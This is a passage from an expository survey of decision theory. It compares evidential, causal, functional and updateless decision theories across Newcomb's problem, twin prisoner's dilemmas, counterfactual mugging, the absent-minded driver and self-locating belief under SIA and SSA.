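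The paralysed hand fails this test and the signal passes. In the kitten example, the hand's movement also passes, because sending the signal would cause it. Keeping the hand still is harder to classify, because some infected agents can't do it. An event should therefore count as an output only if both its occurrence and its absence depend on deliberation in every situation the agent considers possible. Only the signal meets this stricter condition.

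An event much later in the chain can also meet this condition. If the kitten purred whenever, and only when, the agent sent the signal, EDT could condition on the purr instead and get the same values. A parasite could also interfere earlier in the chain, by firing the nerve with probability 0.3 whenever an infected agent decided against petting. All the figures above would recur, with the decision in place of the signal and the signal in place of the hand, so the output would have to be the decision.

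The mathematics of Garrabrant and colleagues also shows the problem with treating the hand's movement as the action. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of acts, a set of states of the environment, and one possible world for each combination of an act and a state. If the acts are sending and withholding the signal, every combination has a world, including withholding the signal while the parasite moves the hand. If the acts are moving the hand and keeping it still, no world combines a still hand with a parasite that is moving it. A theorist can fill this gap with a coarser description that records only whether the agent is infected and whether its hand moves, but that description leaves out why the agent does not fully control the hand.

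### Whether the test assumes causation

"Depends on" and "bring about" are causal terms. A causalist can therefore argue that EDT needs causation to list the acts, and that an evidentialist has no good reason to ignore causation when evaluating them.

One answer is that identifying options and ranking them are separate tasks. Hedden treats them separately, and notes that his argument about options does not depend on whether expected utility is evidential or causal. An evidentialist can hold that causation determines which events are the agent's options, while conditional probability determines how good each option is. This view is consistent, but an evidentialist who adopts it must give up on explaining rational choice without causal notions.

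An evidentialist who wants to keep that ambition can state the test in terms of belief. Schwarz considers a condition on which a proposition is an option only if the agent could rationally become certain of it merely by making a decision. The hand's staying still fails this condition, because an agent that has decided to withhold the signal is still only 90% sure that the hand will stay still. But the condition allows options that a causalist would reject. If Newcomb's predictor were infallible, deciding to take one box would make the agent certain that the box contained the million, so taking one box and finding the million there could count as an option. EDT's verdict would stay the same, since the million already has probability 1 given that the agent takes one box. Schwarz also thinks that a decision cannot make an agent certain of any ordinary proposition, even one about the agent's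 own nerves, in which case no ordinary proposition would meet the condition.

Schwarz's labels avoid that problem. The agent can be certain which label it has selected, because the label makes no claim about the physical world. The agent needs only the probabilities of outcomes given each label. Schwarz allows that evidentialists may prefer to speak of what *will* happen if the agent selects a label instead of what *would* happen. He also suggests that the labels might explain why people feel they should treat their choices as interventions, though he leaves open whether the labels justify that feeling.

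The theorist who describes the agent still needs a causal claim, because a label represents a signal only if selecting the label reliably produces the signal. This is awkward for Price, who defines causal dependence by its role in deliberation. He would need to know what the agent's acts were before he could say what depends on them, but the causal test uses dependence to identify the acts. Other evidentialists can accept a causal test for outputs and still take one box in Newcomb's problem. The million does not depend causally on their deliberation, so it is not part of their act, but EDT uses only its probability given that act.

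## Choosing a policy or an algorithm instead of a single act

An agent's decision has causes, such as the agent's character or, if the agent is a machine, its program. A theorist can therefore treat the agent as choosing whatever produces the decision, rather than the decision itself or the nerve signal. This change alone makes a causal agent take one box in Newcomb's problem.

### Intervening on a disposition

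Suppose every agent arrives with a disposition either to take one box or to take both, and always acts on it. The two dispositions are equally common. The predictor examines the agent's disposition beforehand and reads it correctly 99% of the time. The causal graph has two branches:

disposition → prediction → contents of the opaque box → payoff

disposition → act → payoff

An intervention on the act cuts the arrow from the disposition to the act, so CDT favours taking both boxes by $1,000, as before.

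An intervention on the disposition leaves both branches intact. Giving the agent the one-boxing disposition makes the million 99% likely and is worth $990,000. Giving it the two-boxing disposition makes the million 1% likely and is worth $11,000. EDT assigns the same values to the two acts. This calculation uses the same causal rule as one that intervenes on the act, but applies the intervention to the disposition instead.

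The values match EDT's for two reasons. The act reveals the disposition perfectly, so conditioning on one is the same as conditioning on the other. The disposition also has no causes in the graph, so conditioning on it is the same as intervening on it. If agents acted against their dispositions 5% of the time, an agent who took one box would have only a 94.1% chance of getting the million, and EDT would value that act at $941,000. The one-boxing disposition would be worth $990,050, including $50 for the 5% chance of taking the extra thousand by mistake.

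In the parasite problem, the disposition has a cause if the parasite works by making its host disposed to pet kittens. Intervening on the disposition cuts the arrow from the parasite, so the probability of infection stays at 0.5. With the payoffs used earlier, a disposition to pet is worth −4 and a disposition to decline −5, whereas EDT values petting at −7 and declining at −2. An agent who evaluates dispositions causally therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem and pets the kitten in the parasite problem, the choices that Everitt and colleagues consider correct.

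In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) reach the same two verdicts by imagining binding commitments. Before the predictor made its prediction, a follower of CDT would gladly commit to taking one box, because the commitment would cause a better prediction. She would refuse to commit to not smoking in the problem where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, because the commitment would not remove the lesion.

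### A node for every rule

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives a systematic way to draw such cases. Each variable has a second node, called its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which plays the role of the disposition. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the decision rule to the prediction's mechanism.

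Let U be the agent's utility, D its decision, R its decision rule and o what it has observed. Each theory then maximises a different expected value:

EDT: E[U | D = d, o]

CDT: E[U | do(D = d), o]

FDT: E[U | do(R = r)]

Unlike CDT, Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) intervenes on the rule instead of the decision and leaves out the observation. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory with both features updateless.

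A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows the effect of leaving out the observation. The first box holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second if it expects the agent to take only that box when it is visibly full. An agent who sees the million gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, and both EDT and CDT recommend this. But if the predictor is 99% accurate, agents who would take both average only $11,000, because they rarely see the million. Agents who would take only the full box, but take the $1,000 when the second box is empty, average 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Choosing a rule instead of an act doesn't help an agent that still conditions on what it sees, because once it is certain that the box is full, the best rule is to take both.

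This problem makes sense only if the predictor predicts the agent's rule. If the predictor predicted the act itself, an agent could make every prediction wrong by taking one box when the second box was empty and both boxes when it was full.

FDT also differs from CDT in what the intervention affects. Suppose two machines run the same source code and play the prisoner's dilemma against each other. One could intervene on the first machine's rule by changing the compiled program on that machine, which leaves the other machine alone. Or one could imagine that the source code compiles differently everywhere, which changes both. MacDermott and colleagues call a graph of the latter sort a logical-causal model, and FDT uses it. Combining the two distinctions gives six theories:

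| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Dilemma against a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| FDT that conditions on observations | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

For a causal agent, cooperation with the twin depends on whether it regards itself as one machine or as the algorithm that both machines run. Garrabrant had treated this choice as a separate dimension on which decision theories differ. MacDermott and colleagues drop that dimension because it "appears irrelevant to evidentialists". They argue that evidence about what one decides here and now is also evidence about what similar agents decide in similar situations, and vice versa.

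This is right if the physical act and the algorithm's output always occur together, because conditioning on either then rules out the same possibilities. It can fail if one can occur without the other. In the kitten example, the parasite could move the hand without a signal from the agent, and EDT gave opposite advice depending on which of the two events counted as the action. A robot whose arm sometimes moves without a command would face the same problem. MacDermott and colleagues also mention a possible counterexample in Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which he intended to be evidential and algorithmic but which seems to disagree with updateless EDT about the smoking lesion. They prefer to classify his theory as logical-causal.

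### Updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm is a program S, which receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data and must return a string Y. If S returns Y on input X, then any program that calls S with that input will receive Y, and so will any program that calls a logically equivalent subroutine with the same input.

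Dai then treats the physical universe as a program that runs S, perhaps in several places. The action is now a fact about a computation, so nobody has to specify which nerve signal or movement it is. However, S must work out where the universe depends on its output.

For each possible Y, the algorithm assigns a probability P_Y(E) to every way E in which the programs it cares about might run. It returns the Y that maximises

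Σ P_Y(E) U(E).

No algorithm can deduce everything that follows from its own output, so Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the probabilities. The input X determines which calls to S the choice affects, but the algorithm does not use X to discard the worlds in which it would have received a different input.

Dai's main example is counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100, and a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for the $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. Paying now only loses money, so an agent following EDT or CDT refuses. Dai's algorithm still counts the world in which the coin landed tails. If the predictor is perfect, paying on heads gives an average balance of 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050, and refusing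 gives $100, so an agent running the algorithm pays. According to the reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, CDT and EDT can also recommend paying if the agent thinks it may be the predictor's simulation.

Dai later found that choosing an output separately for each input can stop the algorithm from coordinating with itself. In the entry's example, an agent sees how a coin landed and chooses $10 or $20, but gets nothing if a simulation of it that sees the other side chooses differently. If the agent treats the simulation's choice as independent of its own and thinks the simulation is less than one-third likely to choose $20, it will choose $10.

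In the corrected version, UDT 1.1, the algorithm chooses a complete map from inputs to outputs, which is a policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule precisely. For every map f, the algorithm calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm implements f. It finds the best map and then looks up its answer to the input it has received. In the coin example there are four maps. Always choosing $20 is worth $20, always choosing $10 is worth $10, and the two mixed maps are worth nothing, so the algorithm always chooses $20.

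The word "if" in the definition of M can mean several things, and Dai intends it evidentially. In the comments on riceissa's *Comparison of decision theories* (2019), Dai explains that it was hard to say what it means for an agent to condition on "I make this decision". He thinks treating "I" as a basic term causes all kinds of problems, so he replaced the sentence with a logical statement that a certain source code outputs a certain action or policy. Under UDT, then, the value of a map is the utility the agent would expect if it learned that its program implements that map. To calculate this value, the agent needs probabilities for logical facts that it has not yet worked out, and there is no settled theory of how to assign them.

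### An exact copy under functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares also have the agent choose an algorithm, but they want the choice to be related to its outcome in a way that is more like causation. Their agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its copy to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work properly, they give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems that compute the same function subjunctively depend on it. The predictor in Newcomb's problem subjunctively depends on the agent's function because it has an accurate model of the agent. The lesion in the smoking lesion problem does not, because it tends to cause cancer without any calculation of what the agent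 will do.

In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her exact psychological twin each get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An agent who follows FDT reasons as follows:

1. The twin and I are computing the same function on the same inputs.
2. If the function outputs "cooperate", both of us cooperate and I get $1,000,000.
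3. If it outputs "defect", both of us defect and I get $1,000.
4. No output of the function makes us choose differently, so the other two payoffs are irrelevant and I should cooperate.

Twins who follow CDT both defect, as before, and get only $1,000 each.

FDT can recommend cooperating even if the other player is an imperfect copy of the agent. Suppose the other player gives the same output as the agent with probability r, whatever that output is. Cooperating is then worth $1,000,000 × r, and defecting is worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × r, so FDT recommends cooperating if r is greater than 0.5005. EDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor's accuracy is above the same threshold, as expected from Lewis's proof that the two problems have the same structure.

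### Supposing that a function has a different output

If the twins' function outputs "cooperate" on this input, it could not have output "defect", any more than 6288 + 1048 could have been 7337. To evaluate defecting, the agent must therefore make a mathematically impossible supposition, called a logical counterfactual or counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares insist on using such suppositions but leave open how to calculate what would follow from them.

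Schwarz refereed their paper for a philosophy journal and published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he argues that no good model of such suppositions exists. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If the agent reasoned this way, it would conclude that if the function output "both boxes", the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square. The agent could instead block some of these inferences, but its beliefs would then violate the ordinary laws of probability, since it would be certain of the axioms of arithmetic while denying something they entail.

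Schwarz also worries that FDT may recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another problem. This could happen if changing the function's output in the first problem also changes its output in the second.

Treating the supposed output as if it had been observed does not work either, as a commenter on *What Program Are You* points out. An agent that sees its exact copy pick up an umbrella can infer that its own reasoning favours taking one, and therefore that its evidence points to rain. But an agent that merely considers taking an umbrella should not become more confident of rain.

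In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein try graphical models and proof search. An agent that searches for proofs may find the kind of spurious proof that made the agent in the five-and-ten problem take the smaller bill. With a graphical model, someone must first decide which parts of the world depend on the function. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's epistemic problem. One can estimate the probabilities EDT needs by watching similar agents choose, and those CDT needs by assigning acts to such agents at random. But nobody knows what experiment would reveal the results of changing a function everywhere at once. MacDermott and colleagues suggest updateless EDT as a substitute for FDT, since it needs only correlations and seems to differ from FDT only on problems that may be badly defined.

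*Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) gives a simpler description. Given a computable model of the environment, the agent searches all possible policy programs and picks the one that leads to the most utility. Because it compares different programs, it never has to imagine a program returning an output other than its actual one. But the model must already include every place where the choice of program makes a difference. If the model has a slot for the agent's program but none for the twin's, the search will favour defecting.

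### Supposing that one is a different kind of agent

Schwarz proposes another way to avoid the impossible supposition, which is for the agent to suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Agents of that kind are possible, even if they don't follow FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out by assuming that the agent is certain it follows FDT and keeps this fixed in every supposition, but Schwarz finds that they give no reason for this assumption.

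In Newcomb's problem his suggestion works well, because it amounts to intervening on the disposition that the predictor reads. The prisoner's dilemma against a twin is harder, because the answer depends on the kind of supposition. If I causally suppose that I am a certain kind of agent, my disposition changes but my twin's does not, so I would defect, as updateless CDT recommends. If I suppose it evidentially, my beliefs about both of us change, so I would cooperate. A supposition about the shared function also leads to cooperation, but without relying on evidence, which may be why Yudkowsky and Soares prefer it.

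However, the shared function can also include too much. Schwarz imagines someone who is certain that having children would make his life miserable, but who has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have existed. He values even a miserable existence, so according to FDT he should have children. If he supposed only that he himself was the kind of person who doesn't have children, his father's choice would stay the same and he could avoid the misery.

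### Whether an earlier disposition is an option

A causalist can accept all the calculations about dispositions but deny that they are relevant to an agent already standing in front of the boxes. The predictor examined a disposition that the agent had formed earlier and cannot now change. On this view, the value of $990,000 is a reason to become a one-boxer before the prediction, but afterwards the agent should take both boxes.

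Schwarz presses this objection with a case of blackmail. Someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and knows that nothing similar will ever happen again. FDT recommends refusing, because the blackmailer is very good at predicting how people respond and would probably not have blackmailed someone who would refuse. Schwarz replies that the person is already being blackmailed, and that not being blackmailed "isn't on the table".

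The post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes a more extreme case. A predictor with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion has put a bomb in the left-hand of two boxes because it predicted that the agent would take the right-hand one. The agent can see the bomb, and nobody will ever predict its choices again. FDT still recommends taking the left-hand box and burning to death, because a policy of taking that box, judged before the prediction, carries only a one in a trillion trillion risk of death and saves a little effort. The post proposes keeping such recommendations but treating them as cooperation with one's past self, a consideration separate from decision theory.

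Yudkowsky and Soares would say that their agent chooses the output of a function, which isn't tied to any particular time, rather than an earlier disposition. They argue that even if agents don't control which decision procedure they implement, they do control what they output, and the predictor responds only to that. An agent can therefore act now as it would have committed itself to act. MacDermott and colleagues agree that an agent who does this in the transparent problem gets the same results as one who made the commitment.

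The causalist is right about the disposition if the test is dependence on deliberation, because the disposition existed before the agent began to deliberate and so deliberation can't bring it about. The function's output depends on deliberation only if "depends on" covers logical as well as causal dependence, which is the point in dispute. Better average results don't settle that dispute, since someone who has already seen the bomb does better by taking the other box.

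Schwarz grants that it makes sense to ask which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent to give it the most utility over its lifetime. The engineer does choose among dispositions, as does the policy-maker in Sjölander's model. But the best rule depends on the environment, which might contain someone who punishes followers of FDT. The engineer could also change what the agent cares about. In Schwarz's version of the twin dilemma, each prisoner serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. A prisoner who cares equally about both sentences counts two years for joint silence and ten for every other outcome, so confessing is never better and she can stay silent while following CDT.

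### Taylor's two alternatives

Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* begins with a robot that learns its own source code, code A, and then chooses action X, although it believes it could have chosen Y. Later it runs a simulation of code A and finds that the code always outputs X in that situation. To still say that it could have chosen Y, the robot seems to need a world in which the same code, in the same situation, outputs Y.

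Taylor's first alternative, counterfactual nonrealism, holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had chosen Y. While deliberating, the robot did not know what it would do, and it could consider what followed from each option given what it knew. Once it knows that it chose X, every statement of the form "if I chose Y, then …" is trivially true. An observer with more computing power may know the robot's choice before the robot has decided, so the two may disagree about whether the choice was a good one. The approach also allows spurious proofs.

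Taylor came to prefer the second alternative, policy-dependent source code. A program cannot implement two different policies. If the robot had chosen Y after reading code A, its policy would have been different, so its program would have been different too, and it would have read something other than code A, perhaps code B. This scenario contains no contradiction, but it conflicts with the standard model of an agent, in which what the agent observes depends only on its earlier actions. Here the robot's observation of its own code depends on its whole policy, including what it does later. This blocks the spurious proof, because the robot doesn't assume that it would still have code A if it acted differently.

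The proposal does not determine which other program the robot would have had. A commenter objects that a world with a different program may differ in other ways. Suppose a robot has repeatedly chosen between left and right, and left has always paid $10. A robot that went right after that experience might be likely to exist only in a world where going right paid $100. The robot would then go right for a reward that its own world does not offer.

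Taylor grants that this is a problem but thinks logical counterfactuals have a worse one, because it is easier to imagine a robot with a different goal going right than a perfect maximiser going right when left is obviously better. Taylor also expects policy-dependent source code to have much in common with EDT, since both treat the kind of agent one is as a consequence of one's policy. It may therefore face a version of the smoking lesion problem, in which the process that produced the robot's program plays the role of the lesion.

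## Several copies of one agent

When two machines run the same program on the same input, FDT and UDT treat both outputs as results of one decision. An agent could instead count only one of these outputs as its own, without being sure which. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) applies this distinction to Newcomb's problem. An agent that counts every output as its own influences both the prediction and the choice between the boxes, while an agent that counts only one influences either the prediction or the choice, but not both.

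The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a thought experiment to argue for counting every output. Two identical, deterministic programs occupy identical simulated rooms, light years apart, and each has a whiteboard. Whatever one writes on its board also appears on the other's. Carlsmith argues that each program controls the other's hand in every sense that matters for deciding what to do. A causalist can accept all these facts and still deny that either program controls the other's hand, since nothing travels between the rooms. Counting a single output avoids this dispute because it requires only ordinary causation.

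### A predictor that simulates the agent

Suppose Newcomb's predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent, shows it two simulated boxes, and fills the real opaque box only if the simulation takes one box. The simulation must not be able to tell that it is a simulation. Otherwise, it could take one box while the real agent took both, and the prediction would be wrong. An agent looking at the boxes therefore has reason to assign probability 1/2 to being the simulation. This is a self-locating belief, a belief about which of several systems in the world one is.

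Suppose also that the agent cares only about how much money the real agent gets, whichever of the two it is. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to add $1,000,000. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs $1,000. CDT therefore prefers one box by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

The agent's expectations about its other copy affect the value of each act but not the difference between them:

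| What the agent expects the other copy to do | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $500,500 | $499,500 |
| Take both boxes | $500,500 | $1,000 | $499,500 |

An agent that counts both outputs as its own compares $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,000 for taking both, because its copies cannot choose differently. It therefore takes one box, and CDT gives the same advice as long as the agent's probability of being the simulation is above 1/1001, or about 0.1%.

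Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends CDT by arguing that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate people's thoughts, which is impossible with present technology and may always be. On a functionalist view of consciousness, the simulation would be conscious and could not tell its experience from a real person's, so CDT would recommend one box. If the predictor ran several somewhat unreliable simulations, a participant might do best to choose at random.

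Cooper and colleagues consider the bolder suggestion that an agent should think it might be the prediction even if the predictor doesn't literally simulate it. One possible reason is that whether an agent identifies with something should depend only on how that thing behaves or functions, and an accurate prediction always matches the agent's act.

### Self-indication and self-sampling

The agent's credence in being a simulation is less obvious if the predictor does not always run one. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that tosses a fair coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box with probability 1/2 without running a simulation. On tails, it simulates the agent and predicts whatever the simulation chooses. This predictor is right 75% of the time.

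This problem has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory between the two awakenings. Philosophers disagree about how confident she should be, on waking, that the coin landed heads. "Halfers" answer 1/2, because she already knew that she would wake at least once. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because one in three expected awakenings follows heads.

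Each answer follows from a general rule. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), an agent's credence in being in a situation should be proportional to the expected number of times an agent like it is in that situation. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the agent should keep the probability of each possible world that contains it and divide that probability equally among its copies there. In the coin-tossing version of Newcomb's problem, SIA gives 1/3 each to being the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, and the simulation. SSA gives them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

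With the usual prizes, CDT takes one box under either assumption. Now suppose the transparent box contains $400,000. Before the coin toss, a policy of taking one box is worth $750,000 and a policy of taking both is worth 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $400,000 = $650,000. Once in front of the boxes, an agent that follows CDT reasons as follows:

| Assumption | Credence in being the simulation | Value of one box minus value of both |
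|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1/3 | 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000 ≈ $66,667 |
| SSA | 1/4 | 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000 = −$50,000 |

CDT now recommends the better policy only if the agent uses SIA. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) explains why, using additive games, in which the total payoff is the sum of what each separate choice contributes. A thirder who follows CDT weights her possible awakenings so that her choices maximise the payoff she would have expected in advance. A halfer who follows CDT gives too little weight to awakenings in worlds with many awakenings, so she can choose badly.

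### Taylor's theorem

Taylor proved a related result that doesn't require payoffs to be additive. She calls her setting a memoryless Cartesian environment. It has a set of states, an observation for each state, a set of actions, and a utility for each way the process can end. The current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state. The agent remembers nothing, so its policy can depend only on its current observation, though it may randomize.

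In this setting, copies of an agent are states with the same observation. It makes no difference whether one body passes through them in turn or separate machines occupy them. A theorist must still decide which physical events to represent as the agent's choices. To represent Newcomb's problem, for example, the theorist has to find the simulation within the predictor's machinery and label its output as an action.

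Let N(s) be the expected number of visits to state s under a given policy. Let Q(s, a) be the expected utility of taking action a on one visit to s and following the policy at all other times. After observing o, an agent that combines CDT with SIA assigns action a the value

Σ N(s) Q(s, a) / Σ N(s),

where both sums run over the states that produce o. A policy is consistent with this rule if no action has a higher value than the ones the policy takes, assuming that the agent follows the policy everywhere else.

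In these environments, UDT picks a policy with the highest expected utility as judged from the start. Taylor's theorem states that every such policy is consistent with CDT plus SIA. The proof supposes that one is not and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that, after observing o, the best policy sometimes takes action a although action b has a higher value.
2. Move a small probability ε from a to b.
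3. Each visit to a state s that produces o then gains ε × (Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)) on average. The chance that the change affects two visits in the same run is of order ε², which is negligible when ε is small.
4. The total gain is about ε × Σ N(s) (Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)), which is positive because b has the higher value.
5. The new policy is therefore better than the original one, which was supposed to be the best.

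The proof uses N(s) to count how often a change of policy takes effect. SIA assigns credences in the same proportions, so it suits a theory that evaluates one act at a time.

The theorem also applies to the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where CDT would ordinarily take both. If the predictor simulates the agent in front of a full box, an agent that sees the million may be the simulation, and its choice would then determine whether the real agent finds a million. An agent that expected to take both boxes would be certain that it was the simulation, because the real agent would never see a full box. It would then prefer to take one box, so taking both is inconsistent. A CDT agent that considers whether its observation is simulated therefore arrives at the same policy as UDT, which ignores the observation when choosing.

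### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein introduced a simple test case in 1997. A driver on a motorway passes two identical intersections and, at each one, can't remember whether it is the first. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and continuing past both is worth 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each intersection, the expected payoff is

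4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

A driver with this policy always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second with probability 2/3. SIA therefore gives credence 3/5 to being at the first and 2/5 to being at the second. A driver who continues at the first intersection will continue at the second with probability 2/3, so continuing at the first is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2.

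| Where the driver is | Credence | Exit | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First intersection | 3/5 | 0 | 2 |
| Second intersection | 2/5 | 4 | 1 |
| Expected value | | 8/5 | 8/5 |

The two acts are equally good, so the driver has no reason to change the policy. Their value of 8/5 is higher than the 4/3 expected at the start because SIA gives double weight to trips that reach both intersections, and those trips have higher payoffs. No other value of p is consistent, because continuing would be better than exiting if p were lower and worse if p were higher. Under SSA, a driver who follows CDT is instead indifferent at p ≈ 0.74, and that policy has an expected payoff of about 1.32.

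The converse of Taylor's theorem is false, because some consistent policies are bad. Suppose the payoffs are 1 for exiting at the first intersection, 0 for exiting at the second and 2 for continuing past both. Always continuing is best and gives 2. But a driver who expects always to exit will be certain of being at the first intersection. Exiting there gives 1, while continuing would lead to the second intersection, where the driver would exit and get 0. Always exiting is therefore consistent too. Continuing with probability 1/4 is also consistent, though its expected payoff of 0.875 is lower than that of any other probability.

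CDT has this problem because it changes one act while holding the other copy's act fixed. The drivers at the two intersections would both gain by switching together, but neither would gain by switching alone. UDT changes both acts at once, compares the payoffs of 2 and 1, and continues.

### Self-sampling and EDT

Oesterheld argued that EDT has a similar relation to SSA. An EDT agent treats its act as evidence that every copy with the same observation acts the same way. SSA divides each history's probability equally among the copies in it. When the agent sums the values for all the places it might be, these shares add back up to the history's full probability.

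In the original driver problem, the history in which the driver leaves at the second intersection has probability p(1 − p) and contains two instances of the driver, each of which contributes half of 4p(1 − p). The history in which the driver passes both intersections contributes p² in the same way, so the total is 4p − 3p², which is the payoff expected in advance. EDT with SSA therefore recommends p = 2/3. In the second version it recommends always continuing, so it avoids the bad policies that CDT with SIA allows.

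Combining EDT with SIA counts the same influence twice, because SIA already favours worlds with many copies of the agent, and EDT then treats the agent's act as evidence about all of them. Suppose the coin-tossing predictor puts $600,000 in the transparent box. Taking both boxes is the better policy, since it yields $850,000 on average and taking one yields $750,000. But an EDT agent that uses SIA takes only one, because it values that at about $833,000 and taking both at about $767,000.

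Oesterheld's result has limits when copies make different observations. An agent that chooses separately for each observation may fail to coordinate with itself, as Dai's first algorithm did. If it also regards its act as evidence about copies that see something different, the result no longer holds. Conitzer has shown that someone could then offer the agent a series of bets that together guarantee a loss, and the agent would accept each one.

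### When nobody runs a simulation

Many agents with correlated choices are not exact copies. Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT can still endorse the best policy in such cases, given suitable self-locating beliefs. They define the best policy as the one with the highest expected utility in advance, taking into account everything the policy is evidence about. They describe each correlation with a dependence function, which gives another system's policy for every policy the agent might follow.

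Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 0 if only she cooperates and 2 if both defect. Theodora has to decide twice, with a drug that erases her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora does so each time with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

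This is how Theodora would behave if, each time, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, did what the majority did with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore model the situation as containing seven instances of herself, six of them inside Theodora. SIA gives her a credence of 1/7 that she is the instance that makes her actual choice. The best policy, cooperating with probability about 0.88, is then consistent with CDT. So is the worst policy, cooperating with probability about 0.36, and so is always defecting.

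What Cooper and colleagues can prove depends on the form of the dependence:

| Form of the dependence | Result |
|---|---|
| A fixed rule applied to independent samples of the agent's actions | Every best policy is consistent with CDT and SIA in a model with simulations |
| Any continuous function | Simulations can approximate it as closely as desired, and some sequence of consistent policies approaches the set of best policies |
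| Any differentiable function | Every best policy is consistent with CDT under a generalised version of SIA |
| A function with jumps | In some problems, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make the best policy consistent |

The generalised version weights each system by how strongly it responds to small changes in the agent's policy. In another version of the dilemma, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random a fifth of the time, so if her policy is to cooperate with probability p, she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora's probability of cooperating on each occasion is the square root of Dorothea's, which no finite number of simulations can reproduce exactly. With one permissible set of weights, Dorothea's credence is 1/6 that she is herself and 5/6 that she is Theodora on one of the two occasions. Cooperating lowers her payoff by 2 in the first case and raises it by 0.6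 on average in the second, so under CDT cooperating is better by 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6. Always cooperating is also the best policy to choose in advance.

A simple case shows why jumps cause trouble. Suppose a predictor pays an agent $1,000,000 only if the agent's policy is to go left or right with probability exactly 1/2 each, and going left pays an extra dollar. Tossing a fair coin is the best policy. CDT would accept it only if the agent believed that, if it is the predictor's model, going left reduces the chance of the million by just enough to offset the dollar. If the extra dollar were for going right, the same beliefs would make going right strictly better. Cooper and colleagues do not allow self-locating beliefs to depend on the payoffs, so the agent cannot adjust its beliefs to suit each case.

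Their own impossibility theorem applies to theories that require an agent to give some credence to being any exact copy of itself that has a positive chance of existing, and none to being in a situation that is certain not to arise. They construct a problem in which no such theory makes the best policy consistent with CDT. They also show that they need another assumption, that the systems' random choices are independent once their policies are fixed.

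These credences are hard to interpret as ordinary beliefs about where one is. If Theodora ran a fourth simulation each time and ignored it, Dorothea's credence in being herself would fall from 1/7 to 1/9, but the same policies would still be consistent. Cooper and colleagues point out that infinitely many sets of credences work equally well. A theorist can therefore choose the credences to fit the correlation, and Dorothea need not learn anything further about the world from them.

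### Knowing which copy one is

Carlsmith does not think that uncertainty about who one is can rescue CDT. He first objects that the agent may care only about what happens to itself. Suppose it does, and the predictor will switch off the simulation as soon as the simulation has chosen. If the agent is the simulation, it has nothing to gain either way. If it is real, it gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. If the agent assigns each possibility a credence of 1/2, CDT favours taking both boxes by $500.

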